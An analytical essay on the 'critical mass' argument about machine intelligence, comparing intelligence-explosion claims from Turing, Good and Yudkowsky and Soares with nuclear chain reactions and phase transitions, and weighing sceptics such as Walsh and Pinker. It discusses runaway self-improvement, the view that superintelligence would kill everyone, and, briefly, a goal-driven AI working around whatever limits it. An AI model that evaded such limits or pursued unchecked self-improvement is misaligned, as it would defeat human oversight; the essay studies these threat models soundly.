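# The critical mass argument about machine intelligence, and the case against a threshold

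## The critical mass argument and the three claims inside it

The critical mass argument is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI), once there is enough of it, will change in kind and not only in degree. The name comes from nuclear physics, where a critical mass of uranium is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. With less, each splitting atom causes on average fewer than one other atom to split, and the reaction dies out. Proponents expect AI to grow unremarkably for a long time and then, past some amount, to show abilities or have effects of which the earlier growth gave little warning. Critics reply that adding more of something usually doesn't change what kind of thing it is, that nobody has said where the supposed threshold lies, and that the argument depends on a doubtful likeness between computers and brains.

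If such thresholds exist, watching AI systems steadily improve is a poor way to judge how long people have to prepare. Otherwise, gradual improvement probably gives gradual warning. The dispute is hard to settle partly because writers have used "critical mass" to mean different things since the comparison first appeared.

### From Turing's atomic pile to the intelligence explosion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing was answering an objection he took from Lady Lovelace, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He allowed that one could say a machine responds to an idea a person puts into it and then goes quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. An atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor made of stacked uranium and graphite bricks, behaves the same way if it is too small. A neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large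 enough pile, the disturbance will very likely keep growing until it destroys the pile.

Turing thought that minds show something similar. Most human minds seemed to him "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion are "supercritical", and a single idea presented to one of these may give rise to a whole theory of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. He placed animal minds firmly in the subcritical group. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

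Turing left the question open and did not claim that the comparison proved anything. He described this passage and the one after it as "recitations tending to produce belief". The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*, a page by Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, gives a stronger summary, in which Turing envisaged that machine intelligence could take off once it reached a critical mass. Turing's passage is narrower, because it describes ideas multiplying inside one mind and does not mention machines building better machines. He also did not name a property of minds that corresponds to the size of an atomic pile. He put the threshold within the human species, with most people below it, whereas the best-known recent version of the argument puts it between humans and apes.

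The idea that machines might multiply by building other machines is clearer in the work of the mathematician John von Neumann. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, an essay sceptical of runaway self-improvement, quotes him on a "critical size" for automata. Below that size, the process of automata building other automata is degenerative, but above it the process can become explosive, with each automaton producing others more complex than itself. The essay accepts that a mind may well need a certain level of intelligence to take part in science at all, but argues that a self-improving machine would resemble the scientific community running faster and would reach the same knowledge sooner.

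The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, gave the idea its lasting name, the "intelligence explosion". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most later writers date it to 1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design still better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge keeps this condition in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, but many later quotations omit it.

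### What grows when an AI system grows

An AI system has no single measure of size comparable to the mass of a piece of uranium. Most current systems are neural networks, which are programs made of a very large number of simple arithmetical units joined by connections. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in such a network, mainly the strengths of its connections. In training, an automatic procedure runs through many examples (the training data) and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the output improves. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the amount of training compute, so a claim about scale is incomplete unless we know which one its author means.

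OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model (a system trained on text to predict and produce more of it), had about 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but an unofficial estimate is about 1.8 trillion, which would be growth of roughly a thousandfold in four years. These counts come from *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

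Scale is what goes into a system. Researchers measure what comes out with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets them compare models. The phrase "amount of machine intelligence" can mean either the input or the output. The critical mass argument connects the two by predicting that a smooth rise in input will at some point bring an abrupt change in output. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, pointed out that even the shape of the growth depends on the measure, because intelligence that grows exponentially on one measure grows in a straight line on the logarithm of that measure. A jump on a benchmark might likewise reflect the scoring rule more than a change in the machine.

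### The argument from brain size

Yudkowsky and Soares offer their argument as a reply to the reassurance that smooth progress in AI may suggest slow and predictable change. They mention METR, an organisation that tracks how long a task AI systems can complete, and whose measurements have followed a roughly exponential curve for some years. They answer that a pile of uranium also changes smoothly as one adds to it, up to and through the point where the reaction begins to run away. They then turn to brains. Their reasoning can be set out in the following premises.

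1. In its gross anatomy a human brain is mainly a larger ape brain: three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, with some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex.
2. The brains of human ancestors grew by small steps, and this was enough to open a very large gap between what humans and chimpanzees can do.
3. AI systems are like brains in whatever respect made that growth matter, and they too are growing.
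4. So AI systems will probably cross a comparable threshold.

Premise 3, which we can call the mimicry premise, is that machines are enough like human brains for what happened when brains grew to happen when machines grow. They don't state this premise explicitly, but they rely on it when they move from people to machines in one sentence: "If it can happen with humans, it can probably happen with AIs too." Without it, premises 1 and 2 are only about primates and don't support a conclusion about machines.

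Premise 2 also makes a causal claim, that growth in size was enough to open the gap and that nothing else that changed along with it was responsible. Yudkowsky and Soares are less committed to this than the premise suggests. They write that the decisive change may have been the ability to communicate, a grasp of abstract concepts, something nobody is looking for, or a mixture of factors that each had to be good enough before the whole came together. If it was a mixture, the picture of a pile growing brick by brick is somewhat misleading. A machine with one part missing is a closer comparison, because making the machine bigger would not necessarily supply the part.

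They don't claim to know where the threshold is, writing that people have "no idea where the thresholds are or how close we are to them". Reaching it might take a model three or four times larger than today's, or it might take an entirely different architecture (the basic design of the network) and a decade of research. They also grant that language and science, which transformed human life, need not act as thresholds for machines, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the beginning. The thousandfold increase in their parameter counts is equivalent to about five quadruplings, so if parameters are the counterpart of brain volume, machines have already repeated the step from chimpanzee to human size about five times. A fourfold increase therefore cannot be momentous because of its size alone; it would have to come at the right point, and nobody knows where that is.

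The book's wider case does not depend on the critical mass argument. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI will kill everyone if anyone builds a superintelligence. The If Anyone Builds It supplement explains that this conclusion holds as long as AI systems keep improving until they surpass people, at whatever speed. Thresholds matter to the two writers because people who wait until a machine is slightly better than every human at every mental task may have little time left. A reader can therefore reject either the argument from brain size or the book's main thesis without rejecting the other, and the danger could be real even if there is no threshold.

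### Capability, feedback and impact

The term "critical mass argument" covers at least three separate claims. Turing's is about ideas, Good's is about machines designing machines, and Yudkowsky and Soares's is about brains.

A capability threshold is a scale at which a system gains a qualitatively new ability. The four premises concern this kind of threshold, which could exist on its own. Suppose that language models below some number of parameters cannot play a legal game of chess, and that models above it play well. The new skill would be real and abrupt, but it would not help anyone design a better model, and it would have little effect on people who don't play chess.

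A feedback threshold is the strength of returns at which AI work on AI sustains or accelerates its own progress. Physicists write *k* for the multiplication factor of a chain reaction, which is the average number of new events that each event causes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used the same letter for the return a system gets on thinking that it puts back into improving its thinking. If *k* is below one, the result is a fizzle, and if it is far above one, the result is Good's intelligence explosion. If *k* is slightly above one, the result is what Yudkowsky called "intelligence combustion", modeled on the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. For example, if AI tools speed up AI research a little, so that each improvement leads to slightly more than one further improvement of the same size, progress sustains itself, though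 no single step brings a new kind of ability and the effects arrive over decades.

The argument for feedback can be made without evidence about how ape brains grew. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put Good's reasoning into numbered premises. The key premise is that if there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will be AI far more intelligent still. It rests on the idea that a better designer designs a better designer. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise treat feedback as a further source of thresholds that might operate even if every comparison between machines and humans fails.

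An impact threshold is a level of ability at which effects on the world arrive suddenly. Suppose that self-driving lorries have a few per cent fewer accidents each year, without gaining any new skill or contributing to AI research. In the year that they become safer than human drivers, insurers and regulators change their rules, and most haulage firms switch to them at once. The effect is sudden because these institutions all respond at the same time, even though the lorries improved gradually.

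These thresholds lie on different axes. A capability threshold would be a point on an axis of parameters, data or compute, a feedback threshold a point on an axis of returns to research, and an impact threshold a point on an axis of ability. Locating one does not locate the others, so no single number could be the critical mass of machine intelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critical paper by the philosopher Thorstad, divides the claims in a partly similar way. It defines a singularity hypothesis as one that specifies a quantity, claims that the quantity will undergo accelerated growth, and claims that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The growth claim concerns feedback and the discontinuity claim concerns impact, so an argument for one does not establish the other.

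### The sceptics' answer, and which evidence bears on what

Walsh is a useful representative of the sceptics because he doubted that machine intelligence would run away, even though he expected in 2016 that machines would overtake people within 30 or 40 years. He argued that speed alone does not bring intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, and he quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". He also argued that human intelligence is no special tipping point, and that those who treat it as one do not say whether they mean the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. He distinguished being good at a task from being able to improve one's own capacity for it. Finally, he argued that returns may diminish. If a system gains half its starting level, then a quarter,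 then an eighth, and so on, it can improve for ever without getting past double that level. Walsh conceded that some level of intelligence might still be a tipping point. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, went through Walsh's arguments one by one and came to similar conclusions, but put more weight on the likelihood of a singularity.

The objection about tipping points concerns capability, while the one about diminishing returns counts against feedback and has little bearing on whether a larger model might gain a new skill. These claims also need different evidence. Examples from physics show that a smooth cause sometimes has an abrupt effect, so thresholds are possible in principle, but they don't show that AI has any. Yudkowsky himself noted that he did not intend his account of the nuclear pile as an argument by analogy. The relevant evidence for capability thresholds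 is the comparison of human and ape brains (if the mimicry premise holds), laboratory experiments on networks of different sizes, and the benchmark scores of successive frontier systems (the most capable of their time).

Brains are a much weaker guide to feedback, because humans have never been able to use science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. Yudkowsky takes this as a reason to expect steeper growth from machines, which could make such upgrades, but it is equally a reason to think that human history contains no direct test. Better evidence would come from measuring how much AI speeds up AI research and how quickly further gains become harder to find. Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper reports that intelligence seems to have grown less than proportionally with hardware. If that is right, it counts against a strong feedback effect from hardware,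 but it does not rule out a capability threshold, since intelligence could grow slowly overall and still jump at some point.

The evidence on impact thresholds is mostly historical and concerns how quickly earlier technologies spread once they worked, and what delayed them. Benchmarks cannot settle the question because they measure performance on a test, and when that performance starts to change people's work also depends on costs, laws, and what competitors have already done.

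## What phase changes and chain reactions require in physics

Physicists understand well how a small change in one quantity can transform a large system, both in phase changes, such as water freezing, and in chain reactions, such as the one in a nuclear reactor. Writers on AI often use both as analogies at once, but the two work differently, and neither depends only on the amount of material.

### Anderson's "More Is Different"

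The best-known scientific statement of the idea that quantity can turn into quality is the physicist Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but he denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from them. "Psychology is not applied biology," he wrote, "nor is biology applied chemistry." Chemistry obeys the laws of physics, and molecular biology obeys those of chemistry, but each level needs its own concepts and generalisations.

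Anderson used broken symmetry to explain how new behaviour appears, and he began with small molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of physics do not favour this pyramid over the same pyramid turned inside out, and the nitrogen passes back and forth through the base about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has seen it flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about 40 atoms, spirals in one direction and never changes over, so it lacks the symmetry of the laws that govern it. In very large collections of atoms, the same principle produces crystals, magnets and superconductors. In a column for the American Institute of Physics (1991), Anderson described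 it as the ability of many simple objects to abandon the symmetry of the forces that govern them.

Anderson accepted that some increases in size bring no new kind of behaviour. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy as ammonia, but the extra weight only slows the flipping. He also wrote that mathematically sharp changes occur only in the limit where the number of particles grows without bound. An atomic nucleus, with at most a few hundred particles, only approaches that limit. He warned that there "may well be no useful parallel" between complexity in physics and complexity in biology and culture.

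His paper does offer some support to people who expect AI to surprise us. Physicists knew every law needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before anyone explained it, so someone can know the parts of a system thoroughly and still not foresee what the whole will do. But this is a reason to doubt predictions in general, including the prediction that a new kind of behaviour will appear.

### The parts of a phase change

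A phase change, which physicists usually call a phase transition, requires a control parameter, an order parameter and many units that affect one another. The control parameter is the quantity that someone varies, such as the temperature of a piece of iron. The order parameter, such as the iron's magnetisation, is zero on one side of the threshold and nonzero on the other. The units in iron are its atoms, each of which tends to line up with its neighbours. The change is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinite size, but a piece of iron has so many atoms that the difference hardly matters.

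Increasing a system's size usually makes its threshold sharper but does not move the system past it. Adding more water to a lake at 20°C will not make it freeze. The critical mass argument, by contrast, treats the scale of an AI system as the control parameter, the quantity that determines whether the system crosses the threshold.

The random graph, a simple mathematical model of a network, shows when size can do that job. Take a very large number of nodes and join pairs of them at random, so that each node has *c* links on average. Here *c* is the control parameter. The order parameter is *S*, the share of all nodes that belong to the largest connected cluster. A node is outside this cluster only if none of its neighbours is inside. It has *cS* neighbours inside on average, and because the links fall at random, the probability that it has none is e^(−*cS*). This probability must equal the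 share of nodes outside the cluster, 1 − *S*, which gives

*S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*).

Zero always solves this equation, and when *c* is 1 or less it is the only solution. When *c* is above 1, there is also a positive solution, which describes the actual network. At *c* = 0.9, the largest cluster holds practically none of the nodes. At 1.1 it holds 18 per cent of them, at 1.5 it holds 58 per cent, and at 2 it holds 80 per cent. Above the threshold, there are enough links for small clusters to merge into one that spans the network, though the individual links are no different.

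In a very large random network, the share of nodes in the largest cluster stays at zero until *c*, the average number of links per node, reaches 1. It then rises gradually, at first by about two percentage points for each 0.01 increase in *c*. Some phase changes involve a jump, as when water boils, but others, like this one, involve only a change in slope. In a network of a hundred nodes, even that change is blurred, because clusters of ten or twenty nodes are common just below the threshold.

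Adding nodes has no effect on *S* if the average number of links per node, *c*, stays the same. If instead every pair of nodes has a fixed chance of a link, *c* rises as the network grows, because each new node is another possible neighbour for all the others. Growth alone will then eventually take *c* past the threshold. So whether a larger system behaves differently depends on how its connections change as it grows.

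### How a chain reaction crosses its threshold

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. If the multiplication factor is *k*, one neutron leads on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation, *k*² in the one after that, and so on. If *k* is below 1, these numbers shrink and the total is finite, 1/(1 − *k*). At *k* = 0.99, one neutron leads to about 100 in all, including the first. At *k* = 1.01, it leads to about 21,000 in the thousandth generation alone, and the total grows without limit as long as *k* stays the same.

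These figures are averages, and single chains vary enormously. In the simplest model, a chain at *k* = 1.01 has only about a 2 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. The average of 21,000 comes from roughly two chains in a hundred that have reached about a million neutrons each, while the rest have died out. This variation makes little difference in a reactor, where many chains start every second. It could matter in a process with few starts, which might die out repeatedly even above its threshold.

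AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* describes a pile in which little happens until it reaches critical mass. Little does happen compared with what follows, but anyone measuring the pile would have plenty of warning, because one neutron leads to 10 in all at *k* = 0.9, to 100 at 0.99 and to 1,000 at 0.999.

Enrico Fermi's team used this effect when they built the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in 1942. They stacked graphite and uranium in layers and measured the neutron activity at the centre as they went. Fermi (1952) reported in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* that a standard detector gave 42 counts per minute at layer 15, 470 at layer 36 and 12,400 at layer 54. He divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this activity, because the ratio would fall to zero at the critical point. The ratio was 390 at layer 15 and 9.5 at layer 54,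 and the curve through the measurements reached zero at about layer 56. The team stopped at layer 57. Physicists still assemble nuclear material in a similar way, according to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021).

Yudkowsky argues that Fermi was safe because he understood neutrons and did not simply expect the intensity graph to go on as before. Fermi needed the theory to know which quantity to plot, but theory and earlier tests had not established exactly where the threshold was. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the United States Government's official 1945 account, records that the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi found the right layer by extending a measured trend.

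### Why size and shape matter

A bigger pile has a higher *k* because a smaller fraction of its neutrons escapes. Neutrons start throughout the pile's volume but leave through its surface, and doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four. A sphere has the least surface for its volume, so a flat slab needs more material to reach the same *k*. Fermi estimated that his materials would have had a *k* of about 1.054 in a pile of infinite size. The real pile, with its neutron-absorbing cadmium strips removed, had a *k* of about 1.0006, so roughly 5 per cent of the neutrons were leaking away.

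Size can therefore raise *k* only up to a ceiling, which depends on the materials. If the graphite had been impure enough to push the ceiling below 1, no number of layers would have produced a self-sustaining reaction. Fermi thought that obtaining enough uranium and graphite of the necessary purity was probably the project's greatest difficulty.

For the same reason, there is no single critical mass of uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines critical mass as the quantity necessary for a chain reaction "under given conditions". *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor projects, puts the fuel in Chicago Pile-1 at over 40 tons, most of it uranium oxide. A later American reactor, which slowed the neutrons with heavy water instead of graphite, sustained a chain reaction with 2.8 tons of pure uranium. The last German wartime pile also used heavy water, but it had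 only about 1.5 tons of uranium and did not sustain a chain reaction.

### Delayed neutrons and the first reactor

How fast a reaction grows depends on the time between generations as well as on *k*. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, appear at the instant an atom splits. In an example from an IAEA training page, a prompt neutron takes about 60 millionths of a second to cause the next fission. Delayed neutrons come from the later decay of fission products. They make up 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235, according to DOE's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, part of a US Department of Energy handbook. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* gives their average delay as 12.5 seconds. Even this small share raises the average time between generations to about 0.08 seconds, more than a thousand times the prompt figure.

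While *k* exceeds 1 by less than this 0.65 per cent, prompt neutrons alone cannot keep the reaction going, so its growth has to wait for the delayed ones. Ordinary power reactors run in this range, as Nave points out in *Control Rods for Fission Reactors*. Beyond it a reactor is "prompt critical", and the reaction can grow extremely fast. According to the IAEA page, a reactor at *k* = 1.012 with no delayed neutrons would multiply its power by an 87-digit number in one second.

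Yudkowsky writes that the first reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, or 0.9946 counting only prompt neutrons, and that its intensity doubled every two minutes. He says it would have doubled every tenth of a second with a prompt *k* of 1.0006. The 1.0006 matches Fermi's report, and the 0.9946 follows from it if 0.6 per cent of the neutrons are delayed. The doubling time is less certain. At *k* = 1.0006 the neutrons take about 1,155 generations to double, which is roughly a minute and a half at 0.08 seconds per generation. Fermi's report gives a doubling "every minute" in one place and a "relaxation time" of about two minutes in another. Physicists often use that term for the time in which something grows by a factor of 2.718. If Fermi meant it that way, the doubling time was about 83 seconds, which agrees fairly well with the calculation.

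A doubling time of two minutes is probably too long, and the error compounds. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from If Anyone Builds It, has the radioactivity rising about 16,000-fold in 28 minutes, which is 14 doublings. If it doubled every minute and a half, it would rise more than 200,000-fold. For the tenth of a second, the IAEA's figure of 60 millionths of a second per generation gives 0.07 seconds for 1,155 generations. Neutrons in a graphite pile travel further before the uranium absorbs them, so the time for Fermi's pile would have been longer, though still far too short for anyone to react.

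Yudkowsky's general point still holds after these corrections, since a small change in *k* can turn slow growth into very fast growth. But the same account goes too far in claiming that a reactor explodes if *k* rises 0.65 per cent past the critical point. The IAEA page notes that operators of TRIGA research reactors deliberately take them past prompt critical for short pulses, using specially designed fuel. Whether a reactor explodes depends on how the heat changes *k*. Crossing the first threshold doesn't have to produce anything dramatic either. Fermi's pile reached about half a watt on its first run.

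### Two kinds of threshold with similar mathematics

A phase change alters how a system is organised. When water freezes, molecules that moved about freely take up fixed positions. A process becomes self-sustaining at criticality, the point at which *k* reaches 1. Fermi's team took their pile past that point by pulling out a strip of cadmium, which left the arrangement of the bricks unchanged.

However, the mathematics of phase changes and chain reactions overlaps. Dechenaux, Delcambre and Dumonteil (2022), in *Percolation properties of the neutron population in nuclear reactors*, treat criticality as a phase change between an inactive state, in which chains of neutrons die out, and an active one, in which they can survive indefinitely. When they add a simplified effect of heat, their model belongs to the same mathematical family as directed percolation, the study of networks whose links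 run only one way, such as from earlier events to later ones. *Directed percolation in nuclear safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In a simpler example, the random graph, if *k* replaces *c* in the equation, *S* becomes the probability that a chain started by one neutron never dies out, at least in the simplest model.

Even so, *S* measures the extent of a structure in one case and the survival of a process in the other. A capability threshold in AI would be more like a phase change, because the network would start working differently. A feedback threshold would be more like criticality.

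### What the comparison with AI would need

Turing's atomic pile and its successors are only metaphors until someone says what corresponds to the uranium, the neutrons and the escaping neutrons. A proponent would have to fill in the first four rows of the table below to argue for a phase change, and the last four to argue for a chain reaction.

| Part | In physics | What someone would have to identify in AI |
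|---|---|---|
| Interacting units | Atoms in iron, nodes in a network | Components of a model, and how they affect one another |
| Control parameter | Temperature, links per node | Parameters, data or compute, with a reason why that quantity matters |
| Order parameter | Magnetisation, share of nodes in the largest cluster | A measure that stays near zero and then begins to rise |
| Effect of size | The change is sharper in larger systems | Evidence that the same change is sharper in larger models |
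| Repeating event | One fission causes *k* more | What counts as one improvement, and how many similar ones it leads to |
| Losses | Neutrons that escape or go to waste | Research effort that leads to no further improvement |
| Time between generations | Millionths of a second, or seconds | The time from one improvement to the next |
| Effect of growth on *k* | Heat can lower *k* | Whether progress makes the next improvement easier or harder |

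Researchers can already count parameters and measure compute, and some small trained networks show changes that look like phase changes. Yudkowsky has also suggested a counterpart for the time between neutron generations. He calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can quickly turn its gains into further gains without first building new chip factories, which have roughly the role of delayed neutrons in his analogy.

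The repeating event is much harder to find. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky admitted that a self-improving AI would not be directly analogous to a heap of uranium. One fission is much like another, but a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and there is no common unit for counting discoveries. He thought one might still ask about the AI's average *k* from a distance. That seems reasonable if improvements are numerous and have fairly similar effects, but someone would have to check that they are and do.

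The last row is also a serious problem for the comparison. In the early life of a pile, the neutrons multiply while the bricks stay as they are, so *k* hardly changes. A self-improving AI would change what determines its *k*. Better systems might find the next improvement more easily, or they might use up the easy improvements first. In a power reactor, hotter uranium absorbs more neutrons, which damps sudden rises, so a reaction can pass *k* = 1 and then settle at a steady level. Yudkowsky notes a difference that points the other way. An AI with goals might work around whatever was limiting it, whereas uranium bricks cannot push a cadmium rod back out.

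The nuclear pile analogy can show that a threshold is possible, but not that one is likely in AI, because a pile of impure graphite and uranium could also keep growing smoothly without ever reaching one. It also doesn't indicate where a threshold would be. Even for uranium, the figure ranged from a few tons to over 40, and Fermi had to take measurements on his own pile to find it. One reader commented under Yudkowsky's post that the Fermi story supported only the plausibility of a takeoff, and that Yudkowsky had not yet produced a model to quantify it.

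If Anyone Builds It replies to part of this with an imagined dialogue. One character is content to keep stacking bricks because scientists cannot agree where the danger lies, and the other answers that this disagreement should make him more worried. That is a good answer to someone who treats ignorance as safety. But the worried character already has evidence that the bricks jump in power when people bring them together. Applying his argument to AI would require comparable evidence from AI systems.

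## The sceptics' arguments that more need not mean different

Sceptics of the critical mass argument can accept the physics of thresholds and still ask why machine intelligence should have one. They have four main objections: that speed is no substitute for quality, that the human level is nothing special, that an apparent jump may come from how it was measured, and that nobody can test for a threshold that has no stated location.

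### Faster dogs, faster cars and bigger networks

Walsh adapted his fast-thinking dog from an idea of Vinge's, and uses it against people who expect machines to overtake us because silicon is faster than brain tissue and keeps getting faster. In an extract from his later book *2062: The World That AI Made*, published by Scroll.in, he adds that a dog with a faster brain would still dream of chasing squirrels. Its thoughts would come faster but would not be much deeper, and it would still lack complex language. Scaruffi (2018) argues similarly in *Intelligence is not Artificial* that someone who kept building exponentially faster cars would eventually have one that travelled at close to the speed of light, but it would still be a car.

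Pinker's remark that processing power is no "pixie dust" dates from 2008, when he compared the singularity to domed cities and jet-pack commuting, which futurists had promised in his childhood but never arrived. He gave a fuller reason in a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he describes intelligence as a collection of gadgets, each with knowledge about how to pursue some goal. A system gains such knowledge by forming explanations and testing them against the world, at the pace of real events, so a faster processor does not supply it.

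Speed does sometimes improve the quality of thought. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers an agent that speeds up while its surroundings do not. It has longer to think about each observation, so it should make better decisions, up to some limit set by how little it has observed. If its surroundings speed up equally, nothing changes from its point of view. Yampolskiy mentions the Intel 286, an early processor that was too slow to recognise live speech, which a faster chip can do. That is a real threshold in speed, but the faster chip still needs a program that can recognise speech. Yampolskiy also points out that nobody has tested a sped-up dog. He thinks that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess, but this is at least as speculative as Walsh's guess that it would not.

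The best argument that speed matters comes from the computer scientist Aaronson (2022), who in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* imagines an AI that thinks whatever Albert Einstein would have thought, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then adds sped-up copies of other scientists and artists, and suggests that they would soon be the main intellectual force on earth.

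Pinker replied that a constant speed-up hardly helps when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. Suppose each extra component in a theory multiplies the number of candidates by ten. A search that runs a thousand times faster can then cover theories with only three more components. Aaronson answered that his imaginary AI has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts as well as the extra speed. He is right about his own example, but the talent then has to come from something other than speed. Pinker's second point is harder to answer. Faster scientists would still have to wait for particle accelerators and clinical trials, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold.

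However, when AI developers train a larger network on more data, they change what it learns rather than just speeding up a fixed program. Training determines what the network does with its extra parameters, whereas driving a car harder leaves its design unchanged. Walsh himself wrote that the advances of the mid-2010s had come largely from larger data sets and deeper neural networks. He quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said that earlier networks had broken no records in recognising continuous speech because "they were not big enough". In the exchange on Aaronson's blog, Pinker admitted that his intuitions about what very large networks could do had been wrong.

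Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, found new behaviour of this kind in simulated bodies that had to reach a target. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and provided no demonstrations. Most researchers in this field use networks of about two to five layers, where each layer feeds its results to the next. A humanoid body controlled by a four-layer network fell over or threw itself towards the target, but with a 16-layer network it walked upright. When a wall stood in the way, the body struggled and collapsed with a 64-layer network and vaulted the wall with a 256-layer network.

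Scores in these experiments often jumped at a particular depth that varied by task, such as 8 layers for a simulated ant in a large maze and 64 for the humanoid in a U-shaped one. The number of parameters was a poor predictor of scores. On one humanoid task, a four-layer network with about 35 million parameters did worse than an eight-layer network with fewer than 2 million. As with uranium, the arrangement mattered as well as the amount. Design mattered too. Earlier attempts to deepen such networks had often brought little benefit or even made them worse, and Wang and colleagues had to combine several techniques to keep training stable. They also doubled the depth at most steps, so some of the jumps may be steep but gradual rises that smaller steps would have revealed.

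The dog and the car are therefore good answers to anyone who relies on computing speed alone, but they don't address the claim that larger trained networks may gain new abilities. A closer comparison would be a dog with a larger brain and more to learn from. Even Scaruffi doesn't rule out changes in kind. He recommends studying the phase changes that computing systems go through as they grow, and he cites a sudden change in children, who tend to fail a test of what another person believes at three and find it easy at four. Still, an agent that vaults a wall is only moving towards its target in a new way. The experiment shows that more can bring different behaviour, but it doesn't show that more will bring the kind of difference that separates people from chimpanzees.

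### Whether the human level is a special point

Many descriptions of an intelligence explosion put the tipping point at or near human intelligence. Walsh quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that human-level AI leads quickly to AI above the human level. Walsh sees this as another case of human vanity. Copernicus taught us that the universe does not revolve around the earth, and Darwin taught us that we differ little from the apes. Walsh expects us to learn from AI that human intelligence is nothing special either, and is one region on a spectrum from cockroaches through mice to people.

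Past embarrassments are a weak reason for deciding a question of fact, though. The human level could matter for the modest reason that people currently design AI systems. A machine that matched them at that work could take it over, whatever its rank among possible minds.

Walsh anticipates a version of this reply and says that it "supposes its conclusion". Proponents argue that humans are the only creatures able to design new intelligence, and that the intelligence they design will be free of the slow pace of biological evolution. Walsh objects that this takes for granted that people can design a machine capable of starting a runaway process, which is the point in dispute. His charge is fair if a proponent claims that an explosion will happen. But it fails against the conditional claim that if people build a machine as good at AI research as they are, the machine could repeat what they did,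 because that claim does not assume that people will succeed in building one.

The conditional claim still leaves a gap, because a machine that can repeat its makers' work may not be able to improve on it. In the extract on Scroll.in, Walsh points out that people might build a machine smarter than themselves that cannot itself build anything smarter. Yampolskiy notes that Chalmers fills the gap by assuming that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next system. Walsh challenges that assumption with his argument from diminishing returns.

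Yampolskiy uses the theory of computation to give a different reason for treating the human level as special. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper could compute exactly what a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can compute. That would put human minds in the class of universal machines, which can run any program given enough time and memory. But an ordinary desktop computer is also universal, apart from its limited memory, and it has not set off an intelligence explosion. Universality therefore cannot explain why the human level would be a tipping point.

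*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive" and answers this one with a scheme by the physicist Max Tegmark. Bacteria have hardware and software that both evolved. People have evolved bodies but can rewrite much of their own software by learning. An AI at the human level or beyond could redesign both its hardware and its software. This advantage may well make machines' progress faster than ours. But even a very stupid program can be redesigned, so the scheme does not show how intelligent a machine has to be to do the redesigning well.

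Walsh had earlier conceded that there might be a tipping point, and in *2062* he argued that it probably lies at or above the human level. If it were lower, he reasoned, people could probably start the process today by simulating a machine of that level and using it to build a smarter one. He concluded that the tipping point could be far above us, and that we might not be clever enough to build a machine that reaches it. Yampolskiy raises a similar worry from biology, since people have access to their own source code, their DNA, but do not understand how it produces their intelligence.

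The argument in the Scroll.in extract moves too quickly from being more intelligent than something to being able to simulate it. People are more intelligent than mice, but that does not mean they know how to build one. So a machine below the human level might be enough to start a runaway process, and people might not yet know how to make it. If Walsh's reasoning did succeed, it would make the human level special after all, as the lowest level at which the tipping point could be. He also says in the extract that nobody can measure human intelligence on a single linear scale. If so, it is hard to know what "at or above" means for a machine that programs better than most people but does other things worse.

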